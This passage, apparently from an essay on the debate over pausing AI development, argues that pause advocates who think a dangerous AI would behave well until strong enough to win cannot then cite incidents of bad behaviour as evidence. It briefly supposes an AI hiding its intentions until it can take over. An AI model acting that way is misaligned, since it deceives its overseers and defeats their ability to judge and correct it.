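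Some advocates would reject even this, arguing that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win. They may be right, but they should say so before the pause begins. If good behaviour can't lower their estimate of the danger, they can't count incidents of bad behaviour as evidence for it and should stop citing them.
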